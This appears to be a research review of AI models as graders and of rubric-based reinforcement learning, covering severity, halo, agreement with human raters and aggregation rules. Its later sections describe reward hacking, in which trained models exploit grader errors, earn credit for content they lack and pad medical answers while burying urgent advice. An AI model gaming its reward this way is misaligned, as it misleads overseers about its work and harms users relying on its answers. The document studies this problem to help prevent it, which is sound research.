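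If AI graders behaved like people, they would agree more about which works are better than about what score each deserves. Their scores for different criteria would be too similar, and one overall score would predict most criterion scores about as well as separate scores do. Most direct tests of these predictions use student essays, and the results may not carry over to the output of language models. That output rarely contains spelling mistakes, the best models are often close in quality, and the criteria used to grade it are often narrow yes/no requirements.

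### Severity in essay scoring

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models, including several versions of Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, each score 2,377 essays three times. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, whose essays are scored on five criteria worth up to 200 points each. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters scored every essay. Newer models exist, so the sizes of the errors the study measured may be out of date.

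On the ENEM essays, all 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, between .47 and .56. But Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays an average of 30 points higher than people did, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Someone comparing these two models only by correlation (.50 and .53) would miss this 219-point gap, which is slightly more than one step on every criterion.

The human scores came from essay-correction websites that published no information about their raters, so we can't use them to tell which model had the right standard. These scores may also have lowered the correlations. On the ASAP essays, the best models' scores correlated at .51 to .69 with one trained rater's scores, while the other trained rater's scores correlated with them at .62 to .77.

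The two ASAP raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the score range on any of the four essay tasks, while the eleven models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of the range. Eleven graders will naturally spread more widely than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which were 8 to 15 times as large for the models.

However, the people had been trained and the models had only a written rubric, so untrained people may be a fairer comparison. In Bouwer and colleagues' 2023 experiment, differences in severity made up 35% of the variance in the overall scores that untrained undergraduates gave, compared with about 18% for the models on ENEM.

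With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli estimated the model's average severity from 100 human-scored essays and corrected for it. Wrong fails fell to 10%, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the decisions were still wrong, because applying the same correction to every score can't fix disagreements about individual essays.

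The correction may also stop working when the model or the rubric changes. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average ENEM score by 133 points, while moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. Human raters' standards drift too, but a school usually knows when it has hired a new rater and may not know when a model has been updated. Replacing the analytic rubric with a holistic one also changed severity on the same essays, by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the model.

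### Why repeated calls bring stability without accuracy

Sunkavalli divided the variance in the ENEM scores among its sources, as generalizability theory does for human raters:

| Source | Share of variance | Do repeated calls to one model reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 3.5% | No |
| Essay | 56.7% | No |
| Model's severity | 16.7% | No |
| Model's severity on particular topics | 1.0% | No |
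| Model's liking for particular essays | 14.3% | No |
| Differences between repeated calls | 7.8% | Yes |

The last four rows count as error if the scores have to meet a fixed standard. Even unlimited calls to one model would remove only about a fifth of that error, raising the dependability coefficient for essays on the same topic from .59 to .64. One call to each of three different models would raise it to .81.

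Both figures make the models look more accurate than they are, because the "essay" variance is whatever the 12 models agree about, including any mistakes they share. On three of the four ASAP tasks, even the most accurate model's typical error, after averaging three calls, was larger than the typical difference between the two trained raters. On the other task it was slightly smaller (2.63 points against 2.74).

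A model can be very consistent because of its settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Setting it to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variance in scores between calls, but changed each model's average score by no more than 9 points out of 1,000, so harsh models stayed about as harsh.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found a similar gap when two small models graded other models' answers. Llama 3 8B was more consistent over three attempts than Qwen 2.5 7B (97.3% exact consistency, against 92.3%), but its scores correlated less with human ratings.

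### Is halo worse in AI graders?

Sunkavalli fitted a Rasch model and measured halo as the correlation between a grader's residuals (actual minus expected scores) on different criteria.

The comparison planned in advance suggested that AI graders had at least as much halo as people. Their residuals on the ENEM essays correlated at .26 on average. The trained raters' figures were between .00 and .07 on one ASAP task and .26 on another. But the essays, languages and criteria all differed, so Sunkavalli had 11 models score the two ASAP tasks on the same criteria as the human raters. The result was reversed:

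| Essays | AI graders, median and range | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP task 7 | .19 (.07 to .36) | .36 and .47 |
| ASAP task 8 | .37 (.27 to .58) | .53 and .59 |

The second comparison is better matched, but it is not good evidence that people show more halo than models. The same human scores had produced much lower figures when Sunkavalli analysed them without the models' scores. One likely reason is that, with 11 models and only two people, the estimate of an essay's general quality mostly reflects what the models' scores have in common. A person who thinks an essay is better than that estimate will score it unexpectedly high on every criterion, which looks like halo. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved.

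There is better evidence that separate calls reduce halo. Six of the cheaper models scored 125 ENEM essays again, with a new call for each criterion. The median correlation between residuals fell from .31 to .16, and the correlation fell for five of the six models. Lai and colleagues found something similar when they had different people score each criterion. A model has an advantage over a person here because it starts each call with no memory of its earlier scores.

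The fall in correlation doesn't prove that the criterion scores became more accurate. Separate calls have separate random errors, which would lower the correlation even if the model judged each criterion no better. Some halo could also remain, because the model may form a similar general impression of the essay in each call.

### Holistic and analytic prompts for essays

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on nearly 40,000 essays. They compared a short prompt, which only named the qualities to score, with one that included the full rubric. These are the results for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, as quadratic weighted kappa:

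| Essays | Scoring | Short prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | One holistic score | .53 | .60 |
| ELLIPSE, by learners of English | Six criteria | .32 | .24 |
| DREsS, by learners of English | Three criteria | .41 | .39 |

Kucia and colleagues conclude that models agree with people more on holistic scores than on analytic ones. But each set of essays had only one kind of score, so the comparison also involves different writers, tasks and human raters. The model's harshness also explains much of the gap. With the short prompt, it scored grammar on the ELLIPSE essays an average of 1.04 points lower than the human raters did on a five-point scale, and kappa was .20. The published averages and spreads imply that kappa would have been about .49 without this average difference. The implied correlations with human scores are roughly .4 to .6 for single criteria and .6 for the holistic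 score.

The full rubric helped when the model gave a single holistic score but usually hurt when it scored several criteria. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of many criteria interfere with one another, which is plausible but untested. The full rubric also made the model harsher on most criteria.

The model's scores did not generally track essay length more closely than human scores did. On the holistic essays, the model's scores correlated with word count at .47, compared with .71 for the human scores. On the ELLIPSE essays, the model's correlation was higher (.33 against .18).

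Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, compared the two kinds of prompt on the same essays. Their 140 essays, mostly by Asian learners of English, each had scores from 80 people. They kept the 12 most consistent raters and calculated a reference score for each of ten criteria. They then asked three models to score either one criterion or the essay as a whole, and correlated both results with the reference score for the criterion. Each pair below gives the criterion prompt first and the holistic prompt second:

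| Grader | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | .85, .93 | .81, .92 | .34, .91 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | .75, .74 | .77, .76 | .46, .75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .81, .76 | .82, .77 | .55, .72 |
| One human rater | .74, .76 | .72, .76 | .70, .75 |

GPT-4.1's overall score was the better predictor of all three criteria. For the other two models, the holistic prompt did better only on willingness to communicate. The human results follow the same pattern as GPT-4.1's and fit the finding that most subscores add no information beyond the total score.

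The reference scores for these criteria correlated at .98 or more with the holistic reference score, so almost any good measure of general quality would do well on this test. Some of that correlation may come from a halo effect, because the human raters had to give the holistic score first.

Bannò and colleagues therefore also tested whether graders could identify each writer's relative strengths and weaknesses. They used an accuracy measure on which random guessing scores about 12 out of 100. For weaknesses, GPT-4.1 scored 34 and a single human rater 31. For strengths, GPT-4.1 scored 32 and the human 35. Llama 3.1's average for strengths was slightly higher than the human's, at 36, although the researchers conclude that people are better at recognising strengths. The average of two human raters beat all three models. None of the graders was very good at this task, which is a reason not to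 rely on one grader's profile of a student.

AI graders can come fairly close to agreeing with human raters on total scores as well as human raters agree with each other. *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading* (2026) compared ChatGPT with two instructors, all using the same five criteria, on 930 written answers from three university courses. The intraclass correlation for total scores was .82 between the two instructors, and .70 and .77 between ChatGPT and each instructor. On every criterion, ChatGPT agreed more with the instructors' average than the instructors did with each other. That comparison favors ChatGPT, because an average of two people's scores contains less random error than either person's score.

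### Severity and halo when models grade models

Severity also varies widely when AI graders score other models' answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models judged whether answers to 600 questions were accurate. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56 percentage points, and more detailed prompts lowered it by 29, although the graders' accuracy rarely changed much. Leniency can change without affecting accuracy because a grader may wrongly pass fewer answers but wrongly fail more. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) treats such shifts as a threat to validity, since the answers have not changed.

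Switching AI graders may change the scores without changing the ranking. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash checked reports from three AI research tools against 931 yes/no criteria. The two graders gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time (kappa .53) and ranked the tools in the same order. But Gemini scored OpenAI's tool 15 percentage points higher than Claude did, and Grok's only 4 points higher, so no single correction would make the two graders' scores match.

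Graders sometimes rank answers differently too. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three models grade the same 200 answers for each of its measures. Agreement was low, and the rank correlations were almost as low, so differences in severity can't be the main explanation.

When models grade models, their scores on some criteria seem to measure the same thing. In a factor analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on one factor. The results imply that correctness and style scores correlated at about .81. Safety and conciseness were largely separate. On the same benchmark, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found correlations above .93 between most criteria in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. They also found that graders' criterion scores could leave much of their overall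 verdicts unexplained.

These correlations are probably too high to reflect only real differences in quality, but, as with human raters, we can't tell from them how much of the overlap is halo. *Autorubric* includes more useful test material, 100 artificial conversations in which some answers are, for example, natural but factually wrong. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label for factual accuracy in 87 of them (kappa .64), so it was not judging accuracy by polish alone.

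### One call per criterion or one for the whole rubric?

Separate calls make little difference to how often verdicts on model outputs are right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the two methods using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model made 5,003 judgments on nine sets of work that people had already scored. Two sets were student work, and the others were mostly chatbot answers and conversations.

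Only 4 of the 27 differences in accuracy were statistically significant. Judging the whole rubric at once raised Luna's and Gemini's accuracy by about 6 points on the ELLIPSE essays, but lowered Luna's by 5.3 points on one set of answers and Gemini's by 4.5 on another. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the two gains on essays remained clearly significant. Accuracy rose partly because both models graded less harshly when they saw all the criteria together, with Luna's essay scores going from 1.28 levels too low to 1.05.

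The case for separate calls is therefore weaker than the reduction in halo suggests. They needed 4.9 times as many requests and cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. They may still be worthwhile for diagnostic profiles, where distinguishing between criteria matters more than the verdicts' average accuracy.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report for the research organisation RAND, recommend a single rubric in a single call. They tested five older models against expert scores. These are the average errors on two sets of model outputs, as a share of the score range:

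| Grader | Harmful requests: single rubric | Harmful requests: split into criteria | Biology answers: single rubric | Biology answers: one call per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | .098 | .235 | .120 | .144 |
| GPT-4o | .105 | .196 | .131 | .146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | .114 | .218 | .152 | .136 |
| GPT-4o mini | .146 | .251 | .175 | .148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | .133 | .387 | .263 | .155 |

Splitting the rubric clearly made scores worse for the answers to harmful requests. But another model divided the original rubric into criteria, and the researchers set the weights using artificial examples. The human score was the sum of three people's verdicts on whether the answer was harmful. The result is good evidence against generating criteria this way, but weak evidence against criteria chosen by experts.

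The biology answers are a fairer test because each question already had its own list of required items. Scoring each item in a separate call helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, perhaps because smaller models are worse at keeping track of many requirements at once. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. On a third set, records of AI agents ordering DNA, the single rubric did better for all five models.

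### Several graders, the same mistakes

A second human rater works well because two people's errors are largely independent, but different AI models' errors are often related. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of the two ways of judging, the AI graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets that used graded scales.

The study also tested Jev, a model that gives probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no explanation. On Jev's 84 most confident errors on those sets, the other graders gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. If the errors were independent, they would have matched about 50% of the time. Taking the middle verdict of several graders was never significantly more accurate than using the best single grader. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody would know in advance which grader was best.

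Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human label. Where several people had scored the work, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on judgments that had also divided the human raters. The remaining errors can't be explained this way.

Choosing graders from different companies may help somewhat. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared five open-weight graders and found that they disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, after allowing for differences in how they used the scale. Three versions of one model therefore provide less information than three independent raters. But mixing families did not reduce the number of graders needed.

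### Agreement with physicians

HealthBench is a benchmark of chatbot replies to health questions, and it includes physicians' judgments of whether replies meet its criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, when judging one criterion at a time, Luna matched the majority of physicians on 70% of judgments, DeepSeek on 76% and Gemini on 80%.

On 50 judgments with at least three physicians, a physician matched the others about 87% of the time. When the AI graders judged the whole rubric at once, Gemini reached 87%, DeepSeek 82% and Luna 63%. Only Luna was significantly worse than the physicians. A good AI grader may therefore be about as reliable as one physician on these criteria, but 50 judgments from 20 replies are too few to rely on.

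Raw agreement can also be misleading. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), graders that ignored the quality in question still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. *LiveMedBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, follows HealthBench in using macro F1, which averages a grader's performance on met and unmet criteria. If 90% of criteria are met, a grader that always answers "met" is right 90% of the time but has a macro F1 of only .47. *LiveMedBench* also measures agreement between two physicians the same way, which gives a realistic target for the grader.

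### Do written reasons explain the score?

An AI grader's written reasons are weak evidence of how it reached a score. An explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it. One written before the verdict could have, but even a plausible reason may not be the one that determined the score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that graders' explanations often look coherent even when they are wrong, and *Autorubric* calls such explanations post-hoc rationalisations.

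A grader's reason may also be true but too vague to explain the score. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and three AI graders scored answers from the Thai bar exam. One answer reached the right conclusion but left out a decisive legal citation. The human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8, and the AI graders gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. All the AI graders correctly named the missing section of the law, but that didn't explain why the answer deserved a 6 instead of a 1 or an 8. The scoring rules didn't specify how much the omission should count.

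Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that written reasons aren't necessary for accuracy either. Jev and a similar model, Perplexity's Decider, write no reasons, yet each was significantly less accurate than the ordinary AI graders in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

A better test would change the feature that the explanation mentions. If the explanation is that an essay lost marks for spelling, researchers can correct the spelling and have the same grader score the essay again. If the score stays the same, spelling probably wasn't the reason. This is easier with a model than with a person, because the model keeps no memory of the first version.

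### Which predictions held?

| Prediction from human raters | Student essays | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Graders agree more on order than on level | Held | Held in some studies, but not in *MÖVE* |
| Differences in severity are as small as among trained people | Failed | No matched comparison with people |
| Scoring criteria together increases halo | Held | Likely, but not separated from real overlap |
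| Halo is about as strong as in people | Unresolved | Untested |
| An overall score predicts criteria as well as separate scores do | Held for GPT-4.1, mixed for two other models | Untested |
| Repeating one grader leaves most of the error | Held | Consistency and accuracy also came apart |
| Adding different graders makes scores more accurate | Untested | Little gain over the best single grader |
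| The choice of task causes more error than the choice of grader | Untested | Not tested directly |

Some faults of AI graders have no obvious human counterpart. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one model refused to grade a quarter of the items in one test, while another graded all of them. Rewording the prompt can also change whether a model answers. If a program drops the missing verdicts, the average covers only the items that the model graded.

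The most important gap in the evidence concerns the last prediction in the table. In Sunkavalli's study, the variance for "essay" includes any person-by-task variance. Separating the two would require several texts from each student, with every grader scoring all of them. Such a study wouldn't cost much, since Sunkavalli's 110,571 calls cost about $460.

The same design is even easier with models, because a model can answer as many prompts as researchers like. Many existing benchmarks may have too few prompts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* estimates that differences on a five-point scale could be noise if they are smaller than a threshold of 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark. The median reported improvement was 0.28 points.

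## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric?

A model trained against a rubric nearly always gets better at meeting the criteria, at least according to its grader, but its answers don't always improve. In some experiments quality improved at first and then fell while the reward kept rising, and in one the answers became much less suitable within 50 training steps. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises but the quality it stands for stays the same or gets worse. Grading mistakes, gaps in the rubric, and the rule that combines many verdicts into one number all contribute to it.

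### The training loop

Rubric training is a form of reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-rewarded answers more likely. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a typical version. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and an AI grader checks each answer against a rubric written for that prompt. If criterion *j* has weight *w*ⱼ, and *c*ⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

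*r* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ).

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They worded pitfalls so that an answer earns the credit by avoiding the mistake. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, an answer that fails only the essential one still earns 1.9 of the 2.9 available points, a score of 0.66.

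Most of the studies in this section use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4.

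A grader's severity therefore matters less in training than in scoring essays, because subtracting 0.1 from every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. A bias toward long answers does change them, because answers in a group differ in length. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### One score per criterion or one for the whole answer

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads all the criteria with their labels and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. This is close to holistic scoring by a rater who can refer to an analytic rubric.

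They compared both methods with a reward that used no rubric, for which the same grader, GPT-4o-mini, simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. The model in training was Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It trained on about 20,000 prompts in medicine and another 20,000 in science, with rubrics that other models had written from reference answers. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with rubric-free scoring, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. (These are relative gains, not percentage points.)

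A smaller experiment shows how much of the gain came from the reference answers. These are scores on 1,000 HealthBench prompts that the model had not trained on:

| What the grader used during training | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
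| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone helped about as much as a rubric alone, and a rubric based on a reference answer helped more than either. In a related test, leaving out the pitfalls did not change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models find it hard to write useful pitfalls because they have to anticipate how answers will go wrong.

The HealthBench gains may overstate the improvement. HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so any grading mistake the model learned to exploit could have raised both scores. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more trustworthy, because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong.

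### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a similar 7-billion-parameter model with two different graders. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three much stronger models on 83% of verdicts in medicine and 76% in science. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with them on 92% in both. ("Untrained" here means before rubric training. The model could already answer questions.)

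Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the grader had just begun to give credit. They calculated what share of this new credit all three stronger models rejected:

| Grader during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

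These percentages probably exaggerate the exploitation. A grader that makes random mistakes will keep giving some undeserved new credit even if the model never learns to exploit it. Once the model stops improving, it earns little new credit that it deserves, so the undeserved share rises even without exploitation. The scores are better evidence of exploitation. With GPT-4o-mini as grader, the training reward rose sharply while the stronger models' scores levelled off. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended.

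Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the grader gave credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted something that was only related to the requirement. Rubric writers could prevent many of the mistakes in the first group by splitting compound criteria.

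Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that the grader had judged to meet a criterion and had another model delete the content the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 70%. When the edit removed only generic statements and kept the required content, the figures were 93% and 95%. In one example, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived, and the grader gave credit to an answer that said only that guidelines vary by region.

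### What the rubric leaves out

A better grader can't penalise faults that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger grader against the untrained model's. These judges chose the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78% when they didn't.

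Their ratings on a seven-point scale suggest why the untrained model was preferred. Training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. The longer answers also contained more false claims, so length alone can't explain the preference.

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and 9% was for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, answers went from meeting 28% of the "include" criteria to meeting 43%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The rubrics therefore show construct underrepresentation, and training produced the narrowing one would expect from it. Mahmoud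 and colleagues note that their evidence for the cause is only correlational.

### Higher coverage, less suitable answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the weighted sum itself is a large part of the problem. The researchers trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and gave their medical answers two scores. Coverage is the HealthBench score on each prompt's detailed criteria, the kind of rubric used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

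With the weighted sum, the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in verbose text.

The researchers then kept the wording of the criteria and changed how they counted. They also tested their own method, ProRubric, which rewrites 20 to 30 criteria as two to five broader requirements. Each requirement earns credit only if the answer meets all of it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. These are some of the results for the 4-billion model:

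| Reward during training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that the answer must meet in full | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
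| Weighted sum, plus one criterion about appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric, plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria restored about a third of the lost appropriateness, and using a single overall score restored 38%, both without reducing coverage. Shorter answers and heavier weights on critical criteria hardly helped. This is good evidence that the method of aggregation matters, and it fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that implicit aggregation worked best.

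The criteria may also have been part of the problem. Adding one that asked for an answer that stays on the question and suits the person asking restored nearly as much as grouping did. The researchers don't count this addition as part of their method because it asks for almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria. But a rubric writer who knows that a criterion is missing should presumably add it.

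No version of the reward in the table restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. A strong penalty for drifting from the untrained model came close (49.3) but lost most of the gain in coverage. Training the model to imitate ready-made answers, each chosen with a rubric as the best of six, raised appropriateness to 66.3. The rubric was therefore useful for choosing examples, even though maximising a sum of its criteria lowered appropriateness. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the examples came from outside the model and could have contained things it would never have written by itself. Imitation also lowered the model's score on medical exam questions by nearly 6 points.

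Appropriateness fell under all three AI graders the researchers tried, but by different amounts. It fell 28 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave the scores in the table, 19 when scored by GPT-5.6 Luna, and 8 when scored by a model from the same family as the training grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' judgments almost as well as the average physician did (.62 against .65 on a measure that balances met and unmet criteria).

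### Science, conversation and writing

The harm was smaller outside medicine, and in writing the training clearly helped. For this comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored answers in each domain on the same four questions, such as whether the answer dealt with the main request first and left out unhelpful material. Two graders also compared the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing a rubric:

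| Domain | Change in appropriateness, weighted sum | Change in appropriateness, ProRubric | Preferred the untrained model to the weighted-sum model: DeepSeek | Preferred the untrained model to the weighted-sum model: GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% | 90% |
| General conversation | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% | 1% |

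(The preferences leave out ties and pairs in which a grader changed its verdict when the answers swapped places.)

In science, the two graders disagreed about whether extra completeness was worth the extra length, so it's hard to call the trained model worse. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't establish why, but suggests that a model may work new material into a story or essay instead of adding it at the end. The writing rubrics were also harder to satisfy with little effort, because merely naming a listed item earned almost nothing. At least in this experiment, the formulaic essays that some state tests encouraged are therefore a poor guide to how rubric training affects a model's writing.

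### What a sum pays for

The researchers also measured the incentives before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the weighted-sum reward changed, on a scale of 100:

- Naming a concrete item on the list without discussing it added 7.3 points.
- Recommending a needless high-risk test added 0.3.
- Deleting the most important advice cost 0.9.
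- Rewording the answer without changing its meaning added 1.1.

An answer could therefore drop its key advice, name one more item and earn a higher reward. When the same criteria earned credit only when a whole group was met, naming one more item no longer raised the reward.

Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria, which a model meets with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The third might be a clear instruction to get emergency help. If the reward is their weighted sum, its expected value is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3. Raising any one of the three probabilities therefore raises the expected reward by one-third as much.

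Under a conjunctive rule that requires all three criteria, the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.144, if the model's successes on them are independent. Each criterion then pays at a rate equal to the product of the other two probabilities:

| Criterion | Probability now | Rate under a sum | Rate under a conjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
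| Third | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

The conjunctive rule gives the most reward for improving the weakest criterion. A sum rewards easy and hard criteria equally, so a model tends to improve wherever improvement is easiest. With only three criteria, the easy gains soon run out, but with 30, a model can keep earning points for reminders and background facts for a long time before it has to get a difficult decision right.

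The conjunctive rule works badly when a model rarely meets any of the criteria. If all three probabilities were 0.1, an increase in any one of them would raise the expected reward by only a hundredth as much. Most groups of answers would also contain no successes, leaving the model little to learn from. Even with the probabilities in the table, about 29% of groups of eight answers would receive no reward (0.856⁸). When the researchers merged each rubric into a single requirement, all the answers received the same reward in about two-thirds of the groups, and coverage was slightly lower than with several requirements.

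The incentive argument is plausible but doesn't explain everything. If it is right, a model trained with a conjunctive reward should finish nearly complete groups of criteria first. Models trained with this reward did so, but so did models trained with a plain sum. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each requirement also did about as well as the all-or-nothing version (36.3 against 36.8). The advantage may come from having the grader judge related criteria together rather than from the all-or-nothing rule.

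### Making some criteria depend on others

Most researchers have tested their remedies on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models, and several used GPT-4o-mini, now an old and weak model, as the grader. Larger models may write better answers, but they may also be better at finding mistakes to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The share of undeserved new credit rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had with 7 billion parameters.

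One remedy is a gate, which sets the whole reward to zero if the answer fails an essential criterion. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used one to train a 30-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The reward was zero if the answer failed one essential criterion or only partly met two of them. Otherwise it was the usual weighted sum. Across 15 benchmarks, the average score was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than after training on the correctness of the final answer alone. The gate was only one part of the method, so these gains are only weak evidence that gates help. Where possible, the grader only copied out a value, such as a time or a number, and a program compared it with the right answer. This makes a gate much safer, because the grader makes fewer mistakes that would reduce a good answer's reward to zero.

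Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, found that strict gates can do more harm than good. In their version, a criterion earns nothing if the answer fails another criterion on which it depends. An answer shouldn't get credit for using evidence well, for instance, if the evidence is false. They compared three rewards on two models, using benchmarks in health, writing and law. These are the average scores:

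| Model | Plain sum | Strict gates | Gradual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The gradual version, called GEAR, reduces a criterion's credit instead of removing it. Let *p* be the grader's score for the dependent criterion, *q* the probability that the answer meets the condition behind it, and λ the share of credit that remains if the condition fails. The adjusted score is

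*p* × [*q* + (1 − *q*)λ].

Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for its use of evidence, but there is a 0.3 chance that the evidence is correct. With λ at 0.2, the adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. A plain sum would count the full 0.9, and a strict gate would count nothing if the grader judged the evidence wrong.

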